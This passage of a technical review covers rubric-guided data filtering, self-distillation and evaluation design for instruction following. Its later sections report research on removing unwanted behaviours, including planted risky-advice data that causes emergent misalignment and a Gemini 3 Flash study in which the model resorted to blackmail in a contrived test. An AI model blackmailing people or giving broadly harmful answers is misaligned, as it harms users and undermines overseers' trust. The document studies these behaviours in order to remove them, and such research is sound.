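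After SFT, the student listed requirements more reliably than it met them. When a separate model checked its answers, they met criteria carrying only 59% of the total weight in the student's own rubrics for IFEval and 60% for IFBench. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 69% and 78%, partly by rewarding answers that met the student's own rubric. SFT has no such reward, but a developer could discard training examples in which the teacher's answer fails the teacher's rubric.

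A rubric can help the model that wrote it even if it doesn't describe quality well. Yu and colleagues trained one version with rewards only for meeting its own rubrics and using the correct format. It averaged 57.2 on instruction following, close to the best result. But when another model judged answers using this version's rubrics, it was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% using rubrics from the model trained only with SFT.

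### A teacher that sees the rubric

The remaining procedure keeps the explanation out of the student's text altogether. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, call it rubric-conditioned self-distillation. The student answers a prompt *x* on its own. A copy of the model, which acts as the teacher, reads the same answer with the rubric *r* in view and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

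$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *ŷ* is the student's answer and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose a student that tends to overlook the banned word has just written "the air makes blue light". It gives "scatter" a probability of 0.8 and "bounce" 0.2, while the teacher, with the ban in its rubric, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that point is

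$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15$$

The correction is close to zero at words where the student and teacher agree, so it falls mainly on the words that the rubric affects. A filter or weight, by contrast, treats every word in the answer the same. Unlike ordinary SFT, which uses fixed examples, this method trains the student on its own answers.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with six sets of mostly scientific questions:

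| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 65.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with an overall grade | 69.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with rubric scores | 69.6 |
| Teacher sees a reference answer | 69.7 |
| Teacher sees a rubric for the question | 70.6 |
| Teacher sees a rubric for a different question | 70.0 |
| Teacher sees one generic rubric | 69.9 |

The method had the highest average of the main approaches, and SFT on worked reasoning did slightly worse than no training. But a rubric for the wrong question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained. As with the irrelevant sentence about boxes, most of the benefit did not come from the explanation's content. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher used the reference answer to make up for bad rubrics, but in their formula the teacher is given only the question and the rubric at this stage. More likely,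 any list of criteria prompts the teacher to answer more carefully, and the student learns to do the same.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, tested a similar method on medical and scientific prompts from RubricHub. They first measured how much their models improved when the prompt included the rubric. One 7-billion-parameter model's medical score rose from 33 to 78. They then trained each model, without showing it the rubric, to match a frozen copy of itself that did see it. This recovered only about 20% of the gains in medicine and 11% in science.

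Even so, the method matched reinforcement learning that used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Across four models, it raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.9 on scientific ones, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for reinforcement learning. The method needed no judge during training, while reinforcement learning needed about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone. With a stronger judge, reinforcement learning did better on science.

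Rezaei and colleagues also found that the rubric can leak into the student's text. When the teacher reasons before answering, its reasoning may refer to criteria the student has never seen. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss improved results by 2 to 4 points.

### Scientific rationales and critiques

Experts' published reasons are another possible source of training text. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) extracted 32,557 technical problems from scientific papers, each with a solution and the authors' reason for choosing it. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models to write either the solution alone or the reason followed by the solution, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. GPT-5 graded the results for 156 new problems on a scale from 1 to 10.

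For Qwen3-32B, adding reasons raised the score for novelty from 3.09 to 3.80 and the score for technical detail from 3.22 to 4.05. But the model had scored 4.21 and 4.53 before this training, so training still lowered both scores, and the reasons only made the drops smaller. The solutions in the dataset average 38 words, and imitating such short texts may explain the drop in detail. The reasons made no clear difference for the other model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

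In an audit against the original papers, 74.3% of the extracted reasons were the authors' own justifications, and 61.5% of the records were correct in every respect. Cohen and Hope describe the training experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement learning.

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, used SFT alone to teach models to criticise and repair answers. For each criterion, the model reads an answer and writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggested change and a revised answer, in that order. GPT-5 wrote more than a million such examples, and the researchers kept only those for which Claude and Gemini models gave the same score. They then left out parts of the training text:

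| Training text | Correlation with reference scores | Answers improved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and revision | 0.941 | 73.5 |
| Without the reason | 0.932 | 60.5 |
| Without the suggestion | 0.930 | 61.6 |
| Revision only | – | 62.4 |

These results are consistent with the order in which the model writes the parts. The score comes before the reason and so can't draw on it, and removing the reason hardly affected the score. The revision comes after the reason, and removing the reason lowered the share of improved answers by 13 points. But removing only the reason did no better than keeping only the revision, so the parts seem to help mainly in combination.

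Training on the critiques gave a smaller advantage over models without this training. A 7-billion-parameter model improved 69.5% of answers before the training and 73.2% after it. GPT-5 also judged the revisions, so the model may have gained partly by imitating its judge. The task was to revise an existing answer for one criterion, so the results don't show that training on critiques would improve the model's first attempt.

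### Reasons written after the answer

Developers often have good answers without explanations, and a model can easily write explanations afterwards. Whether these explanations give the real reasons depends on whether a "reason" means how the teacher arrived at the answer or which features make the answer good.

We can't tell from the text alone how the teacher arrived at its answer. GPT-4.1 gave moral reasons for moving the spider outdoors in one version, and in another it recommended the same thing to avoid mess. Both explanations fit the advice, but neither necessarily describes what led the model to give it.

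An inaccurate account of the teacher's reasoning can still be useful in training. In the Anthropic experiments, Claude rewrote finished answers while consulting the constitution, and this step accounted for most of the improvement. When a user asks for advice, good reasons are part of a good answer. Reasons written after the answer may be less useful when the student has to work out an unknown answer, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

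It is easier to check whether an explanation names what makes the answer good, because the developer can compare it with the rubric. Suppose the explanation for answer C, which describes blue light bouncing off gas, praises the answer's simple words. Answer C meets that criterion, but the criterion is worth only 2 of the 14 points. An explanation that mentions the correct cause, the length and the absence of the banned word covers 11 points. A program could assemble such an explanation from the verdicts, or reject any explanation that cites an unmet criterion or leaves out a required one.

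This check depends on the verdicts being right. If the judge wrongly accepts the claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, the explanation will include praise for giving the correct cause, and the student will train on the error in both the answer and the explanation.

Accurate reasons may also do little to improve answers that come before them, since they can then affect those answers only through the shared parameters. De la Fuente and Conmy varied the position of the sentence about boxes from first to fifth, and the habit still spread to 95.6% of the other answers. But the boxed answer came at the end of each solution, so the sentence probably almost never followed it. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to train one model with the reasons before the answers and another with the same reasons after the same answers, then test both on explicit requirements.

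## Testing whether instruction following improved

Suppose a developer filters a pool of examples with a rubric, trains one model on the selected tenth and another on the whole pool, and tests both on IFEval. The first scores 45% and the second scores 49%. The selected examples may have been the wrong ones, or they may have been good but too few. The developer needs to train more models to find out which.

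### Which models to compare

A fair test uses at least four training sets with the same starting model:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Examples selected with the rubric | The method under test |
| The same number of random examples | Isolates the effect of the selection |
| The same number of examples with the longest answers | Checks whether the rubric does better than sorting by length |
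| The whole pool | Checks whether training on fewer examples is worthwhile |

*OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing training examples that include images, uses the same random and length controls.

Let *F*, *R* and *S* be the scores of the models trained on the full pool, the random examples and the selected examples. The gap between the full and selected sets then splits into two parts:

$$F - S = \underbrace{(F - R)}_{\text{cost of a smaller set}} - \underbrace{(S - R)}_{\text{gain from selection}}$$

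If the random model scores 40%, training on the smaller set lowered the score by 9 points and using the rubric recovered 5 of them, so the developer should keep the rubric and collect more data. If the random model scores 47%, training on the smaller set lowered the score by only 2 points and using the rubric lowered it by another 2.

A random control set of the same size can still have different prompts from the selected set. For example, a filter that drops every prompt the teacher failed leaves the easier prompts. If the pool has several answers per prompt, the control should use the same prompts as the selected set, with randomly chosen answers, as the 3DCodeFactory study did with its tasks.

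The evaluation should also include a test in which code checks explicit requirements, preferably including kinds absent from the training data. For requirements that code can't check, the evaluation judge should come from a different model family than the judge that filtered the data. Otherwise the student may score higher because it has learned the filtering judge's preferences.

### How large a difference has to be

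IFEval has 541 prompts, so a prompt-level score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The comparison becomes more precise if the developer goes through the prompts one by one. Suppose model A alone passes *b* of the *n* prompts and model B alone passes *c*. The difference between their scores and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

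If A alone passes 60 prompts and B alone passes 40, A leads by 3.7 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

This calculation accounts only for chance in which prompts are in the test. Training again with a different random seed changes the order of the examples and produces a somewhat different model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) notes moderate variance on IFEval among its models and attributes slight differences to noise. Developers should therefore train each model several times and draw a new random subset for each run of the random control.

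### Training settings can reverse a verdict

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had curated for quality and variety, with the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. They chose two common values for each of four settings (learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes over the data) and trained Llama-2-7B on both datasets with all 16 combinations. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers.

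Moon and colleagues name five combinations of settings under which the Alpaca examples looked better and two under which LIMA did. Changing the settings alone could have a large effect. With LIMA as the training data both times, one combination beat another on 142 of 180 prompts and lost on 31.

The best combinations used 15 passes in batches of 256. Most of the earlier studies surveyed had used three passes for datasets of this size. At that batch size, three passes amount to about 12 updates, so a small dataset may do badly simply because the model has hardly trained on it. At the best settings tested, the Alpaca examples were arguably better, which agrees with the study that introduced them.

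Moon and colleagues recommend reporting each dataset's result with the settings that work best for that dataset. Many selection studies instead use the same settings for every dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), for example, trains on 10,000 examples per method and keeps the training configuration and evaluation the same. This stops researchers from tuning only their own method, but the shared settings may suit some datasets better than others.

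A reasonable compromise is to try the same short list of settings on every dataset and pick the best one for each dataset using separate validation prompts. Picking settings on the test prompts would inflate the test scores, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. With four datasets, four settings and three further runs per dataset at its best setting, this takes 28 training runs.

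The choice of evaluation judge also matters. Moon and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.559 between the judgments of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

### Small subsets that lost on IFEval

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, by Guangzeng Han and Xiaolei Huang, provides the clearest evidence against selection. Han and Huang used five methods to select 10% of two datasets, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each subset. Their own method selects examples that, when placed in the prompt, help the model predict the answers to related instructions. IFD selects examples whose answers are hard to predict even when the model is given the instruction. NUGGETS selects useful demonstrations, SelectIT uses a model's own ratings and uncertainty, and DEITA combines quality, complexity and variety.

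In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, all the subsets beat the full data. Most of the general benchmarks also favoured selection. With Llama and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, for instance, Han and Huang's method raised accuracy on school mathematics from 47.5% to 55.2%. On IFEval, the full data won in all four settings:

| Model and dataset | Full data | Han and Huang's method | IFD | DEITA | NUGGETS | SelectIT |
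|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.83 | 42.37 | 42.31 | 36.87 | 38.55 | 34.11 |
| Llama, WizardLM | about 53 | 51.19 | 49.60 | 49.05 | 50.53 | 52.11 |
| Mistral, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.74 | 38.35 | 35.19 | 33.70 | 32.80 | 32.77 |
| Mistral, WizardLM | 50.92 | 48.43 | 48.48 | 48.13 | 48.15 | 47.75 |

Each figure is the average of IFEval's four scores. Han and Huang ranked coverage above quality because of losses in these scores. On Alpaca-GPT4 the losses are too large to dismiss as noise in the test prompts, but on WizardLM they are only 1 to 5 points, and some could be due to chance.

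The experiment has no random 10% control, so *R* is unknown. The study's only random control used 30% of a medical dataset and was not tested on IFEval. On one medical test, Llama scored 71.3 with the full data, 65.3 with the selected examples and 45.7 with the random ones. Selection recovered most of the points lost by training on less data. If the same happened on IFEval, the selection methods helped, but not enough to make up for discarding 90% of the data.

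*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) also found that reducing the amount of training data hurt performance by itself. Models trained on random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the official Alpaca model, which used all of it. That comparison doesn't show how much IFEval scores would drop.

The number of updates also differed. Han and Huang trained all their models for three passes in batches of 64. With Alpaca-GPT4's 52,000 examples, that is about 2,400 updates on the full data and 240 on a tenth of it. Given what Moon and colleagues found, the models trained on subsets may have needed more passes. Thirty passes over the smaller set would match the number of updates on the full data, but that much repetition could cause overfitting.

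The table also gives some reason to think the choice of examples matters more than a little. When Llama was trained with the same settings on five equal-sized subsets of Alpaca-GPT4, its scores ranged from 34.11 to 42.37. None of the five selection methods checks whether an answer meets its prompt's requirements, so the results provide little evidence about a rubric that does.

### A filter that checks every requirement

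Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter in *DecIF*. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to generate realistic requests and add one to five constraints to each, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The model then checked the constraints for contradictions, such as requiring both Chinese and English, and rewrote the instruction if it found any.

After writing an answer, the model broke the instruction into yes-or-no questions. For a request to write a four-line poem about spring, the questions would be "Is the answer a four-line poem?" and "Is it about spring?" An example entered the training set only if the model answered yes to every question.

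To measure the filter's effect, Hui and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 and 30,000 examples with and without it. They also tested a version without the search for contradictions:

| Training data | IFEval | Multi-IF | FollowBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, no search for contradictions | 71.30 | 48.66 | 52.97 | 48.20 |
| 10,000, no answer filter | 72.14 | 48.72 | 53.68 | 49.90 |
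| 10,000, full method | 75.78 | 49.40 | 55.29 | 50.50 |
| 30,000, no search for contradictions | 73.37 | 51.36 | 53.77 | 52.10 |
| 30,000, no answer filter | 73.92 | 51.01 | 54.26 | 53.20 |
| 30,000, full method | 76.87 | 53.02 | 56.83 | 54.30 |

Multi-IF tests instructions over three turns in several languages, and the LiveBench column covers only that benchmark's instruction-following tasks. The filter raised all eight scores by 0.6 to 3.6 points. In each comparison, the unfiltered set is the same size as the filtered one, a control that Han and Huang's experiment lacks.

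Filtering 10,000 examples helped more than tripling the unfiltered data on IFEval and FollowBench, but less on Multi-IF and LiveBench, so the relative importance of data quality and quantity depended on the test.

Repairing the prompts seems to have mattered at least as much as filtering the answers. In seven of the eight comparisons, scores were lower without the search for contradictions than without the filter. No answer can satisfy contradictory requirements, so training on such a prompt teaches the model to ignore at least one of them.

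The filtered and unfiltered sets may differ in difficulty. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could favour simpler instructions, since an answer is more likely to pass if the prompt asks for little. They could have ruled this out by training on passing and failing answers to the same prompts. They also report only one result for each condition, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

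Most of the constraints in the training data come from IFEval's own list. Both the filtered and unfiltered models had the advantage of this overlap, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But it leaves open whether the filter would help with unfamiliar requirements, such as those in IFBench.

The prompts had a much larger effect than the filter. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.5 on IFEval after training on 10,000 ordinary conversations that users had shared, taken from ShareGPT. With unfiltered DecIF data, it averaged 72.1, and the filter added 3.6 points. The answers in the two datasets also came from different sources, but a developer whose prompts rarely contain explicit requirements should probably add such prompts before refining a filter.

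### Filters that saved data without raising the score

Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, tested a filter on 10,000 examples they had generated with GPT-4o mini. The model identified strengths and weaknesses in LIMA's examples, wrote similar instructions, drafted answers and revised them using that feedback. It then compared each revised answer with its first draft. The filter kept only the examples for which the model chose the revision, about 5,000 in all.

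Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 filtered examples raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.90% to 42.64%. Fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples raised it to 43.96%, so the filtered subset produced 94% of the full-data gain. The full-data result has a standard error of 1.74 points, which makes the two trained models indistinguishable on this measure.

Models trained on random subsets did worse than those trained on filtered ones, so the filter did more than shrink the dataset. With a second filter, which removed instructions with similar wording, a model trained on 8,000 examples reached 42.43%. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the discarded examples may still have had some value.

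AlpacaEval 2 measures overall preference, and the study included no test scored by code. The result therefore supports filtering as a way to save training time but doesn't show whether the filtered model met more requirements.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compared two filters on tests closer to instruction following, but for direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than supervised fine-tuning. In DPO, the student learns from pairs of answers, becoming more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one. Each prompt had a checklist that determined which answer was better. One filter then discarded pairs whose answers had similar total checklist scores, while the other discarded pairs whose answers scored similarly on every criterion.

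The choice between the two filters made almost no difference on FollowBench and InfoBench when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, but performance dropped sharply with both when they discarded 90%. The paper concludes that the checklist scores mattered more than the filtering rule.

This result doesn't transfer directly to SFT, where a filter that keeps every example has no effect. In DPO, the checklist still determines which answer in each pair the student should prefer, even if the filter keeps every pair. The drop at 90% resembles the losses of the 10% subsets on IFEval, but this comparison also lacks a random control.

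### Coverage against quality

"Coverage" can mean how closely a subset resembles the whole pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measure it by sorting the pool into clusters of similar examples. If *P* is the share of the pool in each cluster, *Q* the share of the subset, and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

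*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the section on explanations. Suppose a pool contains essays, code, mathematics and chat in equal proportions. A subset with the same proportions has a JSD of 0. A subset with 70% essays and 10% of each other kind has a JSD of about 0.11. The maximum possible JSD between any two distributions is 0.69.

Pandia and colleagues tested five ways of selecting difficult examples, such as those whose answers the model predicts badly. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on subsets of 1% to 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions, and repeated the training runs. Random selection was consistently competitive, was often the best method, and always had the lowest divergence from the full data.

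Across the combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Coverage may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy, because the correlations seem to combine subsets of different sizes. A larger subset resembles the pool more closely and also gives the model more to learn from.

The researchers then selected for coverage alone, by dividing the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this worked about as well as random selection. On the training mixture for Tülu 3, which spans many subjects, it beat random selection and all the other methods when the subset was small. A developer with a mixed pool should therefore consider a control that draws random examples within each kind of task, as well as a purely random one.

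These experiments support choosing training examples for coverage rather than difficulty, but difficulty isn't the same as quality. None of the five difficulty scores uses written criteria, and the multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model follows explicit requirements.

For instruction following, a subset also needs to cover the kinds of requirement that users make. Clustering examples by their overall content may miss some of these, because a request for an essay with a word limit can look much like one without. Suppose 26 of 52,000 examples contain a particular kind of requirement. A random tenth of the data will include 2.6 of them on average and has a 6% chance of including none. If a quality filter keeps these examples at half that rate, the average falls to 1.3 and the chance of including none rises to 26%.

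Differences in how well the data covered each kind of requirement may explain why the full data worked better in one study and the filtered data in another. Alpaca-GPT4 is a general dataset and may contain few examples of some kinds, so discarding nine tenths of it could leave too few to learn from. DecIF drew constraints from a list of 30 kinds and used an average of 2.6 per prompt. If all kinds were equally common, each would appear about 870 times in 10,000 examples. With each kind already well covered, better answers could make a difference.

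When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 90,000 examples, scores on IFEval, Multi-IF and LiveBench rose and then levelled off or fell, while FollowBench scores kept improving. They suspect overfitting on the rule-based tests. FollowBench also tests how models handle style and situation, where a wider range of examples may keep helping for longer.

### Checking the prompt's requirements or general quality

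Another possible explanation for the conflicting results is that criteria improve instruction following when they check the prompt's own requirements and do little for it when they describe good answers in general. DecIF's results fit this explanation, but the study had no general-quality filter for comparison. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* provides one for DPO. Its experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used prompts from real conversations. In most of them, only the method for deciding which of two answers was better changed:

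| Further training | IFEval | InfoBench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| DPO, judge grades four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 38.7 |
| DPO, judge gives an overall grade | 75.2 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
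| DPO, checklist for each prompt | 78.6 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The IFEval column averages the four scores. Only the checklists raised this average. The Skywork reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gave the best result on AlpacaEval. One of the four general qualities was called "instruction following", but grading answers on it lowered the IFEval score, so asking a judge whether an answer follows instructions apparently works less well than listing the instructions.

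One example suggests why. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. When the judge model gave overall grades, it awarded 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

However, the gain on IFEval was only 1.3 points, and 0.1 on the strictest of the four scores. The method also used code to check some of the requirements, so the checklists may not account for all of the improvement.

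Listing a prompt's requirements wasn't always enough either. When a model wrote the checklists from the prompts alone, the IFEval score was 76.9, slightly below the starting point. The score was 1.7 points higher when the model had also seen answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. That difference may be noise, but it agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that models write better rubrics after seeing sample answers.

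The starting model matters when interpreting the SFT result in the table. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, and training it to imitate a model ten times its size lowered all three scores. In the same study, SFT raised the average IFEval score of the base model, which had no such training, from 38.7 to 43.1. The researchers didn't use their checklists to filter the larger model's answers before SFT. Doing so, and comparing the results with random and general-quality selections of the same size, would test the explanation directly.

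## Filtering to remove an unwanted behaviour

Developers can also use criteria to remove a model's habits. Suppose a student model starts every answer by praising the question, for example with "What a wonderful question!" The obvious plan is to write a criterion for the habit ("opens by praising the question"), have a judge mark every training example that meets it, delete those examples and train again. If the model learned the habit from examples that show it, the new model should not have it.

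OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a verbal habit from ChatGPT. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, where a reward meant to encourage a nerdy personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 also contained many examples with these words. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but it also removed the reward and retired the personality, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

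### Seven habits in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested filtering on its own, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3. They started from a checkpoint taken after pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage on 100 billion tokens that included mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To save compute, they used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT dataset, and trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model.

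They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- leaning towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured each behaviour by grading the model's answers to 100 questions against a rubric.

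Rosser and Lee then scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour. In one method, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each example from −5 to 5 using the behaviour's rubric. In another, a probe scored the model's activations on the example. A third compared the change SFT made to those activations with the change it made to activations on questions that bring out the behaviour. The most elaborate method, EK-FAC, used gradients to estimate each example's influence. For each method, Rosser and Lee removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random. In a second round, they removed the top 25% and made the same comparison.

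Filtering had no significant advantage over random removal for most of the behaviours, and refusal was the only clear exception. Filtering with the probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the model without fine-tuning on all the other behaviours too, so it had probably just learned less from fine-tuning. In a longer test on presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the examples that the judge had flagged. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

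Removing the top 10% of examples, about 2,500, did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 50 examples (0.2%) contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

The judge's instructions may partly explain its failure. They were to ignore the example's topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference to the user or reluctance to disagree, so the judge could have ranked a deferential coding answer above one that comforts an upset user. However, the other methods had no such instructions and also failed. Deleting exactly those 50 or so examples with a keyword search would have tested the simple plan more directly.

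Rosser and Lee also tried to reduce bold text by editing the examples. They deleted every double asterisk, the mark that makes text bold, but the share of the model's answers with bold text did not fall. This is hard to explain, because the edited answers should have taught the model to write the same words without asterisks. One guess is that the headings and lists left in the data encouraged a style that usually includes bold text.

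For refusal, the simple plan worked as expected. Filtering reduced refusals, and training only on coding problems did not increase them. When Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the quarter of examples most strongly linked to refusal, the model began refusing again.

These results come from a small training run that only partly turned the model into an assistant. A judge rated 49% of its answers as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 14.5% before SFT and 98% for the official OLMo 3 model. Filtering might work differently in a full run, where SFT changes the model more.

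### A control with planted bad examples

The filters could have failed simply because they were bad at finding the responsible examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples, retrained the model and counted its misaligned answers:

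| Method of removal | Bad examples removed (%) | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72 |
| Random | 50.3 | 2,981 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 1,751 | 12.15 |
| Change in activations | 67.6 | 1,942 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 1,417 | 2.65 |
| Judge | 97.3 | 163 | 0.00 |
| Known source of each example | 100.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

In the control, the judge used nearly the same instructions as in the main experiment. It found almost all the planted examples, and filtering them out eliminated the behaviour. But the control was easier, because the bad examples came from a separate dataset on one subject and the filter removed half the data, enough to cover all of them. In the main experiment, nobody knew how many examples caused a habit, so removing 10% or 25% of the data may not have been enough.

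EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the method based on changes in activations, but the resulting model gave about twice as many misaligned answers. The number of bad examples left therefore does not fully determine how often the model gives misaligned answers, possibly because some examples do more harm than others.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good examples included. They trained 12 models for each filter. Training on all the examples gave a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate only to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

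Paulo and colleagues also found that training on only 295 of the bad examples (5%) produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. A filter that catches 91.1% of defective examples, like the one in 3DCodeFactory, would leave about 525 of them. Such a filter could still work in an ordinary dataset, where most of the examples are good. In Rosser and Lee's control, the probe left 1,417 bad examples among 4,583 good ones, and the misalignment rate was only 2.65%.

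Filters that need little compute can also miss planted data. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that attribution methods, which estimate each example's effect on a behaviour, reliably found examples whose removal changed emergent misalignment. But simple filtering by a direction in the model's activations sometimes missed all the harmful examples when the training data was about a very different subject from the test.

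### Replacing the answers used to train Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models trained with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished products on safety tests. This makes Gemini's SFT data an obvious place to remove unsafe behaviour, though the researchers don't claim the result holds for other model families.

In June 2026, the same Google DeepMind team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a study of three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotions when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. It also sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

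To find out where these traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changed only the model that wrote the answers, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 did, or when the researchers used OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The traits therefore came largely from the answers, not from the prompts or from pretraining alone.

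The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which the Gemini or OLMo answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. In separate training runs, they replaced the answers to these prompts or dropped the prompts altogether:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
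|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | OLMo answers | Present |
| OLMo answers | Gemini answers | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Still present |
| Dropped | OLMo answers | Still largely absent |

Replacing 5–7% of the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect. The loss suggests why. Let *D* be the selected examples and *y′* the replacement answers. Leaving out the constant that turns each sum into an average, the two losses are

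$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{delete}} = \sum_{i\notin D}\ell(x_i,y_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{replace}} = \sum_{i\notin D}\ell(x_i,y_i) + \sum_{i\in D}\ell(x_i,y'_i)$$

Deleting the selected prompts removes them from the loss, so the student answers similar prompts by generalising from the rest of its training. Suppose it would then doubt the date in 40% of such cases. Deletion provides no training signal to lower that rate, but each replacement answer that accepts the date does.

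The results for date confusion are clearer than those for blackmail. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini and OLMo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Replacing answers on other groups of prompts had no more effect than expected from that share. Almost every replacement affected blackmail, however, so roleplay is only one of several causes. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

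A model can only blackmail someone if it notices that it has an opportunity. The finished OLMo model almost never noticed, and Gemini 3 Flash noticed slightly less often after training on OLMo's answers. Some of the reduction in blackmail may therefore reflect weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour. But of all the models compared, the one trained on OLMo's answers was also the least likely to use blackmail when it did notice an opportunity.

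Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT data to OLMo's prompts, but it hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. They don't know whether Gemini's SFT data contains examples that teach the emotion or whether OLMo's prompts include few situations that would provoke it.

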